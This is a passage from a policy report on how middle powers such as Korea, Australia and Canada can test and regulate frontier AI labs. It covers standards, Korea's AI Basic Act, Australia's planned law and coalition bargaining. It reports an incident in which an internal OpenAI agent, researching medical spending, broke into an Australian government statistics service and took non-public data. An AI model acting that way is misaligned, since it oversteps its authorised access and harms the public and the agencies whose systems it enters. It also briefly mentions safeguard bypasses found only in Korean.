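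The largest companies may prefer their own standard. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American brokers. The companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight.

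Google, OpenAI and Anthropic's plans for an AI safety organisation would cover much of what a safety institute might want to standardise. Li Jia's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* lists support for outside testing before release, rules for reporting incidents, and qualifications for auditors. The White House had reportedly told the three companies to agree among themselves before the government went any further. If they do, their rules will already be in use when a document from Geneva arrives in late 2027. The Korean institute's director told Kim Dong-won that Korea must quickly acquire both frontier technology and the ability to evaluate it to take part in international discussions of AI governance.

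This objection is serious but applies mainly to the frontier labs. Thousands of other companies build products on their models, and a bank in Seoul that buys a chatbot is more likely to ask for an ISO document than for the private rules of three American firms. According to the proposal for part 8, model developers themselves are also increasingly asking for common methods. They could borrow definitions from the international committee or send people to its working groups, as industry groups often do. Middle powers can expect more influence over ordinary AI products than over OpenAI's next model.

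The premise that a method will stay valid is the weakest of the three. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC NP TS 12831* records an earlier project with the same scope as part 2 that was under way by 7 January 2022. If this was the same work under another number, as seems likely, part 2 took nearly four years from that date. That project began before ChatGPT existed. Companies have since sped up their releases and now put out new models every few weeks.

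Part 7 faces the same problem, because its planned schedule runs for 32 months. Between April and December 2026 alone, the best models went from barely completing one test network, The Last Ones, to reliably beating another, Zero Energy. A standard that named either network as the test of a dangerous model would have been out of date before publication. The usual review would not help much, since committees typically revise a standard only every five years, although they can start sooner. Kim points out that when a new ability appears, testers often have to decide again what to test as well as how to measure it.

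Standards should cover the parts of testing that change slowly. A report on a test in 2030 will still need to give the exact model version, the number of attempts, whether the safeguards were on, and who graded the answers. Terms such as "red teaming" will still need an agreed meaning. Rules on these points might have prevented the conflicting counts of GPT-5.5's successes on The Last Ones. The institutes could keep control of the hard tasks, since they can replace them without a committee vote.

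That division of work seems right, but it gives the people who write a standard less control. A company could follow every reporting rule and still choose a test so easy that its report, though clear and complete, would be of little use. Somebody still has to decide which tests are hard enough for a given model. If the standard leaves that to the institutes, whoever has the best tests will shape the rule, which again favours Britain and the labs. Small countries would still benefit from having a way to notice that a test was too easy.

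A government writing AI law can ignore an international document or choose another. The European Union has asked its own standards bodies to write the standards for its AI Act. ETRI presents part 2 as a source of the testing methods that the Korean and European laws need, but neither Korea nor the EU is bound to use it. However, World Trade Organization members are generally expected to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where suitable, so a country that invents its own test may have to justify it. A Technical Specification probably carries less weight in a trade dispute than a full International Standard.

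A government can make a standard matter sooner by putting it into its own contracts. If Canada and Australia required every supplier of AI to their public services to report test results in the same format, companies would have a reason to learn it before any parliament voted on it. The two countries could start with the Canadian institute's guidance and replace it with an international document when one is ready.

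## Testing backed by law in Korea and Australia

A government can use purchasing contracts to impose requirements only on companies that want to sell to it. It needs a law to impose them on any other company, and the companies that train frontier models are foreign to Australia, Canada and Korea.

Legal authority over a foreign developer is a government's power to make a company based abroad do something it would not do voluntarily. Writing the law is easier than enforcing it, which requires finding someone who can accept a legal notice for the company and setting a penalty that costs the company more than it would gain by ignoring the notice.

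A duty to report makes a company tell the government what it knows, for instance that one of its agents has broken into a website. The government learns only what the company has noticed. A duty to admit testers makes the company open its model to outsiders, who may find faults that its own staff missed or played down. A power to stop a release lets the government keep a model off the market even if the company disagrees about the evidence.

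A country can have one of these powers without the others. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists model access, incident reporting and the power to halt deployment as separate gaps in British law. The British institute has better access to models than almost any other, but the committee points out that this access depends on voluntary cooperation. Companies do not have to show the institute a model before release, report incidents to it, or act when it disagrees with them about a model's safety.

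### Korea's AI Basic Act

Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It is meant to promote AI at least as much as to control it. The official English outline from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists 17 articles on developing the technology and the industry, and 10 on ethics and trustworthiness. Parliament amended the Act twice before it took effect, and the second set of amendments became law on 20 January.

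Article 32 sets safety duties for the most powerful AI systems, those trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold the government set in a decree under the Act. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science minister. The developer doesn't have to wait for approval before launching the system or let anyone else test it.

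It is hard to tell whether any model meets the threshold. When the Act took effect, the ministry said that no model in Korea or abroad yet met its criteria, which include computing power, how advanced the technology is, and how widely it could endanger people's lives and rights. On computing power alone, the ministry's claim was already doubtful. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, five times the threshold.

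A well-funded lab can probably pass the threshold fairly easily. A cluster of 100,000 chips working at 40% of their rated speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, at a rental cost of about US$280 million. Several of the best American models of late 2026 have very probably passed the threshold. But labs rarely publish how much computation they used, so the ministry has to accept the developer's figure or estimate the total from what it can learn about the developer's data centres.

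The safety duties are much less likely to cover Korean developers. If the government used all of the first 10,104 chips it bought to train a single model, at the same 40% of rated speed, reaching the threshold would take nearly five months. In practice, it has spread the chips over many projects. For now, the duties therefore apply only to foreign companies, if they apply to anyone. That is defensible, because the most capable models come from abroad, but the ministry has to enforce its strictest AI rules against the companies that are hardest for it to reach.

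Article 36 deals with that problem by requiring some foreign companies to appoint a domestic representative, a person or firm in Korea that answers to the ministry for them. A company without a Korean address must appoint one if it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, at least 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of at least a million Korean users a day. OpenAI and Google are large enough to qualify. The representative submits the safety results, but probably doesn't know how the model was trained. The law treats any breach by the representative as the company's own.

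The Korean institute has no power over the companies. Article 12, which allows the minister to run it, gives it research tasks such as analysing risks, developing evaluation methods and cooperating with other countries. Article 40 gives the minister the power to investigate, including by demanding documents and sending officials to a company's premises if there are signs of a breach. Article 39 allows the ministry to entrust tasks to other bodies, so it could ask the institute to examine a company's safety results, but the institute would need the ministry to obtain anything the company had left out.

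The fines are tiny, with a maximum of 30 million won (about US$20,000). OpenAI spent that much on research and development roughly every half minute in 2025. If the ministry establishes that a company has neglected the frontier safety duties, it must first order the company to correct the breach, and it can fine the company only for disobeying that order.

The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines, so the first could come on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. Until then it intends to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of rights. Companies need time to learn a new law, and Korea did not want to frighten away its own start-ups. But a frontier lab that ignores a dangerous ability should get less leniency than a small firm that forgets to label a chatbot.

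The Act could still matter more than its fines suggest. If the ministry published an order telling an American lab to correct a safety failure, it would worry the Korean banks and hospitals that buy the lab's products. The law also gives officials a reason to ask for documents, not just the opportunity that a memorandum provides. The ministry has not yet published such an order against a frontier lab or used the law to ask one for documents.

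### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time (18 June in California), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then found a way into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the government agency Services Australia, and took public and non-public data.

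Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of old training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, at 2.42 am Canberra time, the team emailed an address that Services Australia provides for the public to report security flaws. The team wrote that a model had found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password, and that OpenAI had found no sign that the model had read patients' records.

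Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The agency's security staff then handled it as an ordinary vulnerability report and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news did not reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian institute until nine days after the email.

The government made the breach public on 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was extremely concerned and that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to NPR's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Five days later, The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that the company had apologised and would set up an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks.

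The institute heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record what its agent had done and another 29 to tell anybody in Australia. The news then took nine days to reach the institute through the Australian government. If a law had given companies three days to report an incident, the institute would have heard by 15 August instead of 10 September. That law would not have shortened the first 54 days, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed. A law would have to make companies monitor their own agents more closely to reduce that delay.

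The last nine days of delay should be the easiest to avoid. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review of the incident, which found that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious attacks but not for novel incidents of this kind. Officials weren't sure how new the incident was, so they did not consider its wider consequences early on. PM&C concluded that technical agencies and the coordinator need to share information faster. A member of the Australian institute would surely have seen at once why an email about a model breaking into a server was unusual, and Services Australia needs no new law to forward such an email.

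The institute could not help with the first response because nobody had told it about the breach. Its documented role came later, when PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the review, issued on 24 September, named it as a collaborator, along with the coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate and Services Australia. The review covered reporting duties, the flow of information within government, and whether existing offences and penalties were strong enough. The institute was therefore advising on rules that could greatly expand its own role. Its expertise made it an obvious choice, but parliament should get a second opinion on how much power to put behind the institute's tests.

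### What the Australian law would require

On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, though it held back the full review at first. Some of the recommendations commit it to little. Under the third, the government need only "consider" compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, and under the eighth, departments are to examine options for changing the criminal law.

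The ministers' announcement went further. A new regulator would enforce Australia's AI Standards, which the Associated Press reports would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) lists six obligations under consideration. Companies would have to

- maintain security controls throughout development and use,
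- identify and manage serious risks,
- notify the government rapidly of incidents,
- allow independent evaluation of their models,
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks, and
- respond when the government updates its standards and rules.

The regulator could penalise a company that refused independent checks or was slow to report an incident. The institute would stay inside the industry department and carry out the checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government plans to put the law to parliament in 2027. Until it passes, the institute still has to ask for access, and the size of the penalties is unknown.

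The evaluations would have been the least useful part of this plan in the case that prompted it. The Medicare agent was an internal model, so a check before public release would have come too late or never happened. The duties to maintain security controls during development and to report address the problem more directly. The British committee also separates the control of models during training and internal use from safety evidence before release. Australia's law should do the same, and its definition of a company that operates in Australia should not depend on whether the company has launched the model there.

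The criminal law has a different gap, because Australian offences for breaking into computers generally require a person who meant to gain access and knew that it was unauthorised. If an agent breaks in on its own while researching medical spending, there may be no such person. The eighth recommendation includes the option of a new "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm that the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to stop. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the June breach, and Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the proposed laws would have covered it.

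The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, already has most of the powers that Australia is considering, and some others. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, with access to their source code if necessary. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, including for refusing access for an evaluation. The Canadian institute has no such powers, so it had to negotiate for OpenAI's protocols.

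| | Duty to report | Duty to admit testers | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | Yes, the results of safety work above the compute threshold | No, though officials can inspect documents and premises if they suspect a breach | No, though the minister can order a company to end a breach |
| Australia (planned for 2027) | Yes, rapid notice of incidents | Yes, to the Australian institute | Not among the six obligations |
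| Canada | No | No | No |
| Britain | No | No | No |
| European Union | Yes, documents on request and serious incidents with the most powerful models | Yes, to the AI Office or experts it appoints | Yes |

Without a power to stop a release, the Australian institute could find that a model helps amateurs make a weapon, and the company could still launch it. The regulator could argue only after the launch that the company had failed to manage a serious risk.

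### If a company refuses access or has no office in Australia

Suppose the law has passed and an American lab declines to let the Australian institute test its next model. The institute reports the refusal, the regulator imposes a penalty, and the lab challenges it in court. Resolving the dispute could take years. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online harm, fined the social media company X A$610,500 in October 2023 for failing to properly answer questions about child abuse material. X argued that the commissioner had sent the questions to Twitter, a company that had ceased to exist in a merger. X lost in the Federal Court a year later and lost its appeal in July 2025.

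The commissioner established the important point that a foreign company can't escape an Australian demand by reorganising itself. But the dispute over the questions took 21 months from the fine to the appeal, and in that time a frontier lab would have replaced a disputed model several times. A daily penalty that starts when a company refuses would put more pressure on it than a single fine. Parliament could also require the company to give access while the court considers the case.

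A lab is more likely to agree to testing and then give testers very little access. If the law only requires companies to "allow independent evaluation", a company could give the institute an ordinary customer account and claim to have complied. The law, or rules made under it, should therefore require that testers get the model before launch, with safeguards removed where necessary, and enough time to test it.

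The case is more awkward when a lab refuses because its own government has forbidden it to cooperate. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreigners from its newest models. If that happened again under the planned law, the lab would have to break either American or Australian law, and it would almost certainly break the Australian one. The regulator could penalise the lab for obeying the US order, but the institute still wouldn't have access to the model. A sensible law would excuse the lab while the order lasted and require it to tell the regulator that the order existed.

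A company with no Australian office can still serve Australians over the internet. American courts do not generally enforce another country's fines, so the regulator would need something in Australia to act on, such as the company's local revenue or the businesses that resell its models. It could ask a court to have the service blocked, but determined users can get round most blocks. Korea's domestic representative would help with delivering notices, but would help with collecting fines only if the company also had to leave a deposit or the representative had to pay. Whether a lab would leave the market rather than comply depends on bargaining power.

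Open-weight models are even harder to regulate. Once Australians have downloaded a model, there is no service to block, and they may have no customer relationship with its developer. The regulator could impose duties on Australian cloud companies that host the model, but it would have no way to reach a person running it at home. The institute doesn't need a duty to admit testers for these models, because it can download them too, but it lacks the chance to test them before release, which can't be undone.

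The law should work best on companies with Australian staff, large Australian customers and a reputation to protect, though these are also the companies most likely to cooperate without it. It would still be useful, because voluntary cooperation has varied with short-term politics and a legal duty would guarantee the institute a fixed minimum. The institute's legal powers are likely to be weakest against a careless developer that sells nothing in Australia.

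### When a test result can lead to a penalty

Compulsory access would remove one source of pressure on the institute. Testers who depend on a lab's goodwill have a reason to soften a bad report, because the lab may not invite them back. A legal right to return would let them be blunt, and companies could not gain an advantage over their rivals by refusing access.

Backing tests with law may make companies less candid. An engineer at a frontier lab might tell a visiting scientist that a safeguard seemed weak in Vietnamese, or that an agent had behaved strangely the week before. If the scientist's report can lead to a penalty, the company's lawyers will want to attend the meeting and will advise the engineer to answer only what the institute asks. The institute would still get the model to test, but without the engineer's hints about where to look.

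The review's fourth recommendation is that the government explore protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, similar to Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules. Under those rules, regulators generally can't use what a company volunteers to the Signals Directorate or the cyber coordinator about an attack against that company, though they can still get the same facts in other ways. The rules are a good model for near misses, which a company could otherwise keep to itself. They fit less well with compulsory reports of serious incidents, because a lab that concealed a breach for months should not gain immunity by finally reporting it.

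There is a precedent in aviation, where NASA, a research agency, has collected confidential reports of mistakes from American pilots since 1976 on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying. NASA removes the names before passing on the reports, and the regulator does not use them for punishment except in cases of accidents or crimes. Pilots trust the arrangement because the body that reads their reports can't take away their licences. This arrangement would be harder to copy for frontier AI because there are so few labs that a description of a near miss would often identify the company. The Australian institute could still receive such reports and pass on only the technical lesson, provided the law protected it from having to hand over the rest.

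Penalties would also change the tests. A scientist can usefully report a success rate with a wide margin of uncertainty, but in court the company's lawyers would demand a single figure. An institute that expects to defend every finding under cross-examination may prefer simple tests with clear results, avoid testing for more unusual risks, and take longer to publish. Letting the regulator order a second, more formal test when it is considering a penalty could limit these effects, because the institute's ordinary research wouldn't have to serve as evidence.

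Australia's planned separation of tester and regulator should help with both problems. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes combining the two roles in Britain by turning the UK AI Security Institute into an independent regulator that sets and enforces safety standards for frontier models. The people who understand a test would then also decide what to do about it, and no finding could get lost on the way to another office. That is a real advantage, given the nine days lost in September. Under the Australian design, the regulator will need some technical staff of its own to judge the institute's reports, and Australia has few such people.

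Separation still seems better for a small institute that needs scientists from the labs to talk to it, but it doesn't make the institute independent. The industry department that would house the testers also deals with frontier labs about data centres and investment, so a minister could have good economic reasons to want a report softened or delayed. Parliament could reduce the temptation by requiring the institute to publish its conclusions within a fixed time and to send them to the regulator and the minister on the same day.

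The gain in access is probably worth some loss of candour. OpenAI showed little candour even before there was any threat of a penalty. It took 29 days to tell Australia about the breach and then sent five paragraphs to a public inbox. A clumsy law could damage a more open relationship, such as the one between Anthropic and the British institute, but the Australian institute does not yet have one to protect.

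The duty to admit testers would also create work for the institute. If six companies each released a new model every two months, the institute would have 36 models a year to examine. Four specialists spending two weeks on each would need 288 working weeks, the full-time work of six or seven people. An institute of about 40 people could manage that, but it needs the same people to build new tests. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked the government to set clear requirements for the skills of those who test high-risk models. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The law should at least let the institute choose which models to examine, so that it doesn't have to spend its time on minor updates.

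## Bargaining position, alone and in a coalition

A fine or a ban will persuade a frontier lab to admit testers only if the lab would rather admit them than leave the country. A government's bargaining position therefore depends on what each side would lose without a deal. If Australian businesses would suffer badly without a model, but its developer would hardly notice losing them as customers, the developer can hold out longer than Australia.

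A country can also influence a developer without threats, by doing good science. The Korean institute found attacks that got past two models' safeguards only in Korean. A developer that sees such a result may fix the fault because it wants a better product. A government has to bargain when the developer understands the evidence but still doesn't want to act, perhaps because three weeks of testing would let a rival launch first.

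### When a company would accept a test

Suppose a government lets a company sell a new model only after independent testers have examined it. If the company leaves, it loses *P*, its yearly profit from that market. If it stays, it pays *C*, the cost of complying, which is mostly staff time and delay. It must also expect other governments to copy the demand, at a cost of *S*. It will accept the condition if

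*P* > *C* + *S*

The figures in the table are invented, in millions of US dollars a year.

| | One country | Five countries, five tests | Five countries, one shared test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit at stake (*P*) | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Cost of complying (*C*) | 60 | 300 | 80 |
| Cost of copies elsewhere (*S*) | 150 | 150 | 30 |
| Total cost | 210 | 450 | 110 |
| Company's choice | Leave | Accept | Accept |
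| Fewest countries that must hold firm | Cannot succeed alone | 4 | 2 |

The company could afford a single country's test, which costs 60 and protects a profit of 100, but it leaves because it expects other countries to copy the requirement. This may be why large companies sometimes fight a small country over a demand they could easily meet.

Five countries that bargain together put 500 at stake, and the company accepts even if each country insists on its own test. A shared test costs somewhat more than one national test, because it has to satisfy five governments, but far less than five national tests. It also makes copying cheaper, since a sixth country can accept the same result. The last row matters because the company will try to persuade members to drop out. The group fails once two of the five leave if they use separate tests, but it can lose three and still succeed if they share one.

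In the model, a government that wanted a lab to pause development, at a cost to the lab of US$50 billion, would need more than 500 countries of this size on its side. A coalition of middle powers could plausibly get a lab to agree to a test, but not to a pause.

So far the company has believed the threat, but it should do so only if the country would rather lose the service than drop the condition. Suppose the country's users would lose 400 a year without the model, and excluding it would prevent harm worth 150. The country would then be worse off carrying out the threat, so the company can safely refuse the condition. Adding four more countries doesn't make the threat more credible, because each of them would still lose 400 to prevent harm worth 150. The threat becomes credible if a rival product has passed the test and users would lose only 50 by switching to it, because that loss is smaller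 than the harm prevented.

Excluding a company also prevents fewer harms than it seems to. The agent that got into the Medicare portal was an internal model, and it could have done so even if OpenAI had never had an Australian customer. A government estimating the benefit of exclusion should count only the harm from domestic use of the company's product.

### What a middle power can bargain with

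Two disputes over news show how well a country can bargain by controlling access to its market. In 2021 Australia prepared a law to make Facebook and Google pay news publishers. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week and restored it once the government had agreed to amendments. Canada passed a similar law in 2023. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Facebook's owner, Meta, removed news from its Canadian services and was still blocking it two years later. Meta had good reason to worry that more countries would adopt such laws, since Canada had already copied Australia's. It also lost little by removing news, because it kept the rest of its Canadian business. A frontier lab could do something similar by withholding its newest model from Canada while continuing to sell the old one, and would then give up only the extra profit from the new model.

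Australia, Canada and Korea together have about 120 million people, roughly a third of the American population. The European Union has about 450 million, and its AI Office already has the legal power to evaluate models. The easiest way for Australia or Canada to join a coalition might therefore be to accept the European test, provided the EU let their institutes contribute to it. Either country would have less say over the test's contents, but a lab would have little reason to object to the expense of a test it had already taken.

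Sites and electricity for data centres give governments a second source of bargaining power, though there is little evidence of how well it works. Nothing in Australia's memorandum with Anthropic, for example, makes a site conditional on a test. A government is in a weak position before construction, when a company can choose among many countries, but its position improves once the company has spent billions on a building it can't move. Economists call this an obsolescing bargain, because the good terms the company won at the start wear away. Companies anticipate this and ask for long guarantees. A government that wants safety conditions should therefore put them in the original approval, since adding them later would deter other investors.

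Australia has made leverage an explicit reason to attract the labs. The review of the Medicare breach, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, recommends that the government keep encouraging them to set up "research, training and safety-related activities" there "to maximise leverage". A fine is easier to collect from a lab with people and equipment in Australia, because they are within reach of its courts. The institute would also find it easier to talk to engineers in Sydney than in San Francisco.

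Australia would also come to depend on the lab. Once a lab employs Australians and buys Australian electricity, ministers will be reluctant to penalise it. Which side has more bargaining power probably depends on what the lab sets up in Australia. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a research office of 100 people would cost the lab US$10 million to move, while Australia would lose US$40 million a year in wages and tax. The lab could then credibly threaten to leave. A computing cluster for training models might cost the lab US$2 billion to abandon and employ few people once built. The cluster would give Australia much more bargaining power, but research offices are easier to attract, and politicians like the jobs they create.

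Korea has more leverage from physical goods than Australia or Canada, because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that supply AI processors with data. Without these chips, American companies could not build enough AI servers. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Brookings, lists this memory and European and Japanese chipmaking equipment among the goods the American AI industry depends on.

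The study nevertheless advises against using these positions as pressure, because that would invite a confrontation. The advice looks right for Korea. Semiconductors are its largest export, so withholding them would hurt it immediately, and the United States could respond by withholding the processors that Korea's own AI programme needs. An American company, Micron, also makes memory and would welcome the orders. A memory shortage would hurt every lab, including those that had admitted testers. Korea could more realistically use its position defensively, because the United States has a reason not to cut it off from American models or chips if it knows that Korea could retaliate.

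Research talent gives a democratic government little bargaining power, because it can pay its scientists to stay but cannot order them to stop working for foreign companies. When reporters asked Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether the country was leading on AI safety, he called its investment in Yoshua Bengio's work "very leading", according to The Canadian Press. But OpenAI would lose nothing it now has if Canada ended that funding.

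Security alliances mostly strengthen the American side. Australia, Canada and Korea rely on the United States for defence, and Washington relies on them for bases and intelligence, but their governments are unlikely to risk these ties over access to a model. Brookings expects that Washington might use security relationships to discourage countries from joining a coalition. It also describes Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, which had 24 signatories, including Japan and Korea. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that described signing it as a commitment incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft was apparently a response to a Chinese organisation, but it did not name China, and its wording could cover a middle-power coalition. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send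 the letter.

### Whether middle powers should try to steer the labs

In June 2026, within a week of the American order that shut off Anthropic's newest models, policy advisers and campaigners met at the British High Commission in Ottawa. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that Bengio opened the discussion by video, saying that Canada and its allies could keep helping to shape a safer path for AI. Other participants, whom BetaKit could not name under the meeting's rules, wanted middle powers to create a new authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China.

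Their case holds only if the middle powers' combined markets are worth more to the labs than a test would cost, which is plausible if the test is cheap and shared. One adviser at the meeting conceded that if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", as the model also predicts.

The coalition must also hold together, and the argument that it would is weaker. A lab could offer Canada early access to its models if Canada left the group, and Washington could offer tariff relief. Canada's position has also shifted. In a January speech at Davos, Carney called on middle powers to work together against greater powers. At the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one. An American-led group would have far more power over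 the labs, but it would use that power for American purposes.

An advocate at the meeting reported that people working on frontier models in California were worried and wanted middle powers "to step up to the plate". This account is second-hand, its sources are anonymous, and worried employees are the most likely to confide in an advocate. They also don't set their companies' policies. But if enough of them feel this way, an institute may get access more easily than the formal agreements suggest.

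The AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that the whole effort is a mistake, because middle powers can't steer AI development in the United States and China. He thinks safety campaigners should instead help them prepare for its effects. This would include defences against criminals who use AI, and plans for an economy in which revenue moves from domestic workers to American labs. A middle power can't tax and redistribute that revenue as a great power could, because it is earned abroad.

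Leicht argues against steering, citing repeated delays in enforcing the European Union's AI Act. Leicht expects any lab that finds a rule too burdensome to ask the US government for help, and considers international agreements even less effective because the United Nations has no power over a matter that a great power cares about. Foreign regulation used to work when officials could build it up quietly, but AI is now too prominent for that. Leicht also believes that campaigns for steering do harm, because American politicians come to see AI safety as a foreign cause and governments elsewhere stop listening to campaigners who ask them to spend their influence on other people's problems.

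Leicht's strongest point is that nobody can regulate American AI companies quietly any more. But public attention can also strengthen a middle power's bargaining position. After the Medicare breach, the Australian government would have had to explain itself to angry voters if it had dropped its demands on OpenAI, which made its threats more believable. The verdict on the AI Act also looks premature, because the EU's powers over general-purpose models took effect only in August 2026. A large fine against an American lab, or Washington's success in preventing one, would be a much better test.

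Leicht says that campaigners have too few people and too little money to pursue both aims. That may be true of campaigners, but a public research agency often serves both aims with the same test. If the Australian institute finds that a model can break into hospital networks, hospitals can use the finding to improve their defences, and ministers can use it to press the lab for better safeguards. The agency can therefore start work without first deciding whether middle powers can steer the labs.

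Brookings addresses a different danger, that a country may depend so heavily on foreign AI that it can no longer refuse what the supplier or the supplier's government wants. The study recommends keeping enough capacity and choice to prevent this. Countries could pool work that needs scale, buy together, make sure they can move their systems between suppliers, and keep open-weight models as a fallback. The study focuses on industrial AI in critical services such as hospitals, ports and electricity grids, where buyers care who controls the system as well as what it costs.

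A country with a good alternative loses less by refusing a deal, which addresses the part of the bargaining problem that a coalition leaves unsolved. The alternatives have to be independent of each other, however. A hospital that can switch between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has three suppliers, but a single American export order could stop all of them. The alternatives must also be safe enough. If Canada excluded a model for failing a test and Canadian companies switched to an untested open-weight model, Canadians might be worse off.

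Developing an alternative would also be expensive. Brookings estimates that a credible programme would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds amount to tens of billions. Korea is closest to having its own alternative. Epoch AI's list of notable AI models for 2025 includes eight from Korea, 59 from the United States and 35 from China, but none of the Korean models matches the best American or Chinese systems. Canada and Australia would mostly have to choose among other countries' products.

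### The declarations of autumn 2026

On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland launched an appeal for tighter control of frontier models. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Anthony Albanese signed for Australia, Mark Carney for Canada and Lawrence Wong for Singapore. According to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), 26 countries had joined by 25 September, but the United States and China had not.

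The leaders want companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" and to give qualified evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region can get trusted evaluations. They also want UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that would set standards, make verification possible, and call governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

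The first request is addressed to companies, but only a government can make a test mandatory, and the signatories did not promise to pass a law. They also didn't say where the thresholds lie or threaten to exclude anyone. In the model's terms, the leaders named a condition without specifying the test or the consequence of refusing it. The Call may still matter, because a government that has signed it will find it harder to object when another signatory acts. Seven weeks later, Australia announced a law that would include independent evaluation.

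Five of the Network's ten members were among the first signatories (Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore). The five that were not include Britain, which has the most experienced testers, and Japan and Korea, whose chip industries would give a coalition most of its material leverage. Their governments' reasons are unclear. Japan and Korea may have feared annoying Washington, but their membership of Pax Silica can't have been the whole obstacle, because the EU is also a member and the Commission's president signed the Call. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement on AI during the country's coming presidency of the G20 (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). A government that hopes to bring the United States and China into such an agreement has some reason not to sign a text they have both declined.

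Carney also suggested, in mid-September, a global "technology stability" body similar to the Financial Stability Board, and Solomon discussed it with other G7 ministers on 22 September. CP24's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that Solomon wants the proposed body to evaluate AI models before their release.

That would make it quite different from the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis and Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The Financial Stability Board watches for dangers to the financial system and coordinates rules, which its members then put into national law. It doesn't inspect banks, and it can't force a country to follow its recommendations. A close copy for AI would leave the testing to national institutes and press governments to accept common methods. Solomon's version would need its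 own testers, secure computers and access to unreleased models, access that even the British institute has had trouble keeping. The close copy would be easier to build and would give small institutes more to do. But the Financial Stability Board includes the United States and China, and without them a technology board would add little to the Call beyond a secretariat.

The next declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, included companies. Six countries and ten AI companies signed it on 9 November at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Canada's Cohere among the companies. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and recognised that the Network could help make results comparable. They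 also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.

| | First signatory of the September Call | First signatory of the Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| Korea | No | No |
| Japan | No | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | No | No |
| United States | No | No |
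| China | No | No |

For an agency, the promise to publish is the most useful part of the declaration. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept it, the Canadian institute could compare their tests with its own without negotiating for every document. But the companies can decide what counts as sensitive. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) classifies the text as a diplomatic statement, which is not a treaty. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no real force. There are no shared limits on risk, and Google and Meta did not sign.

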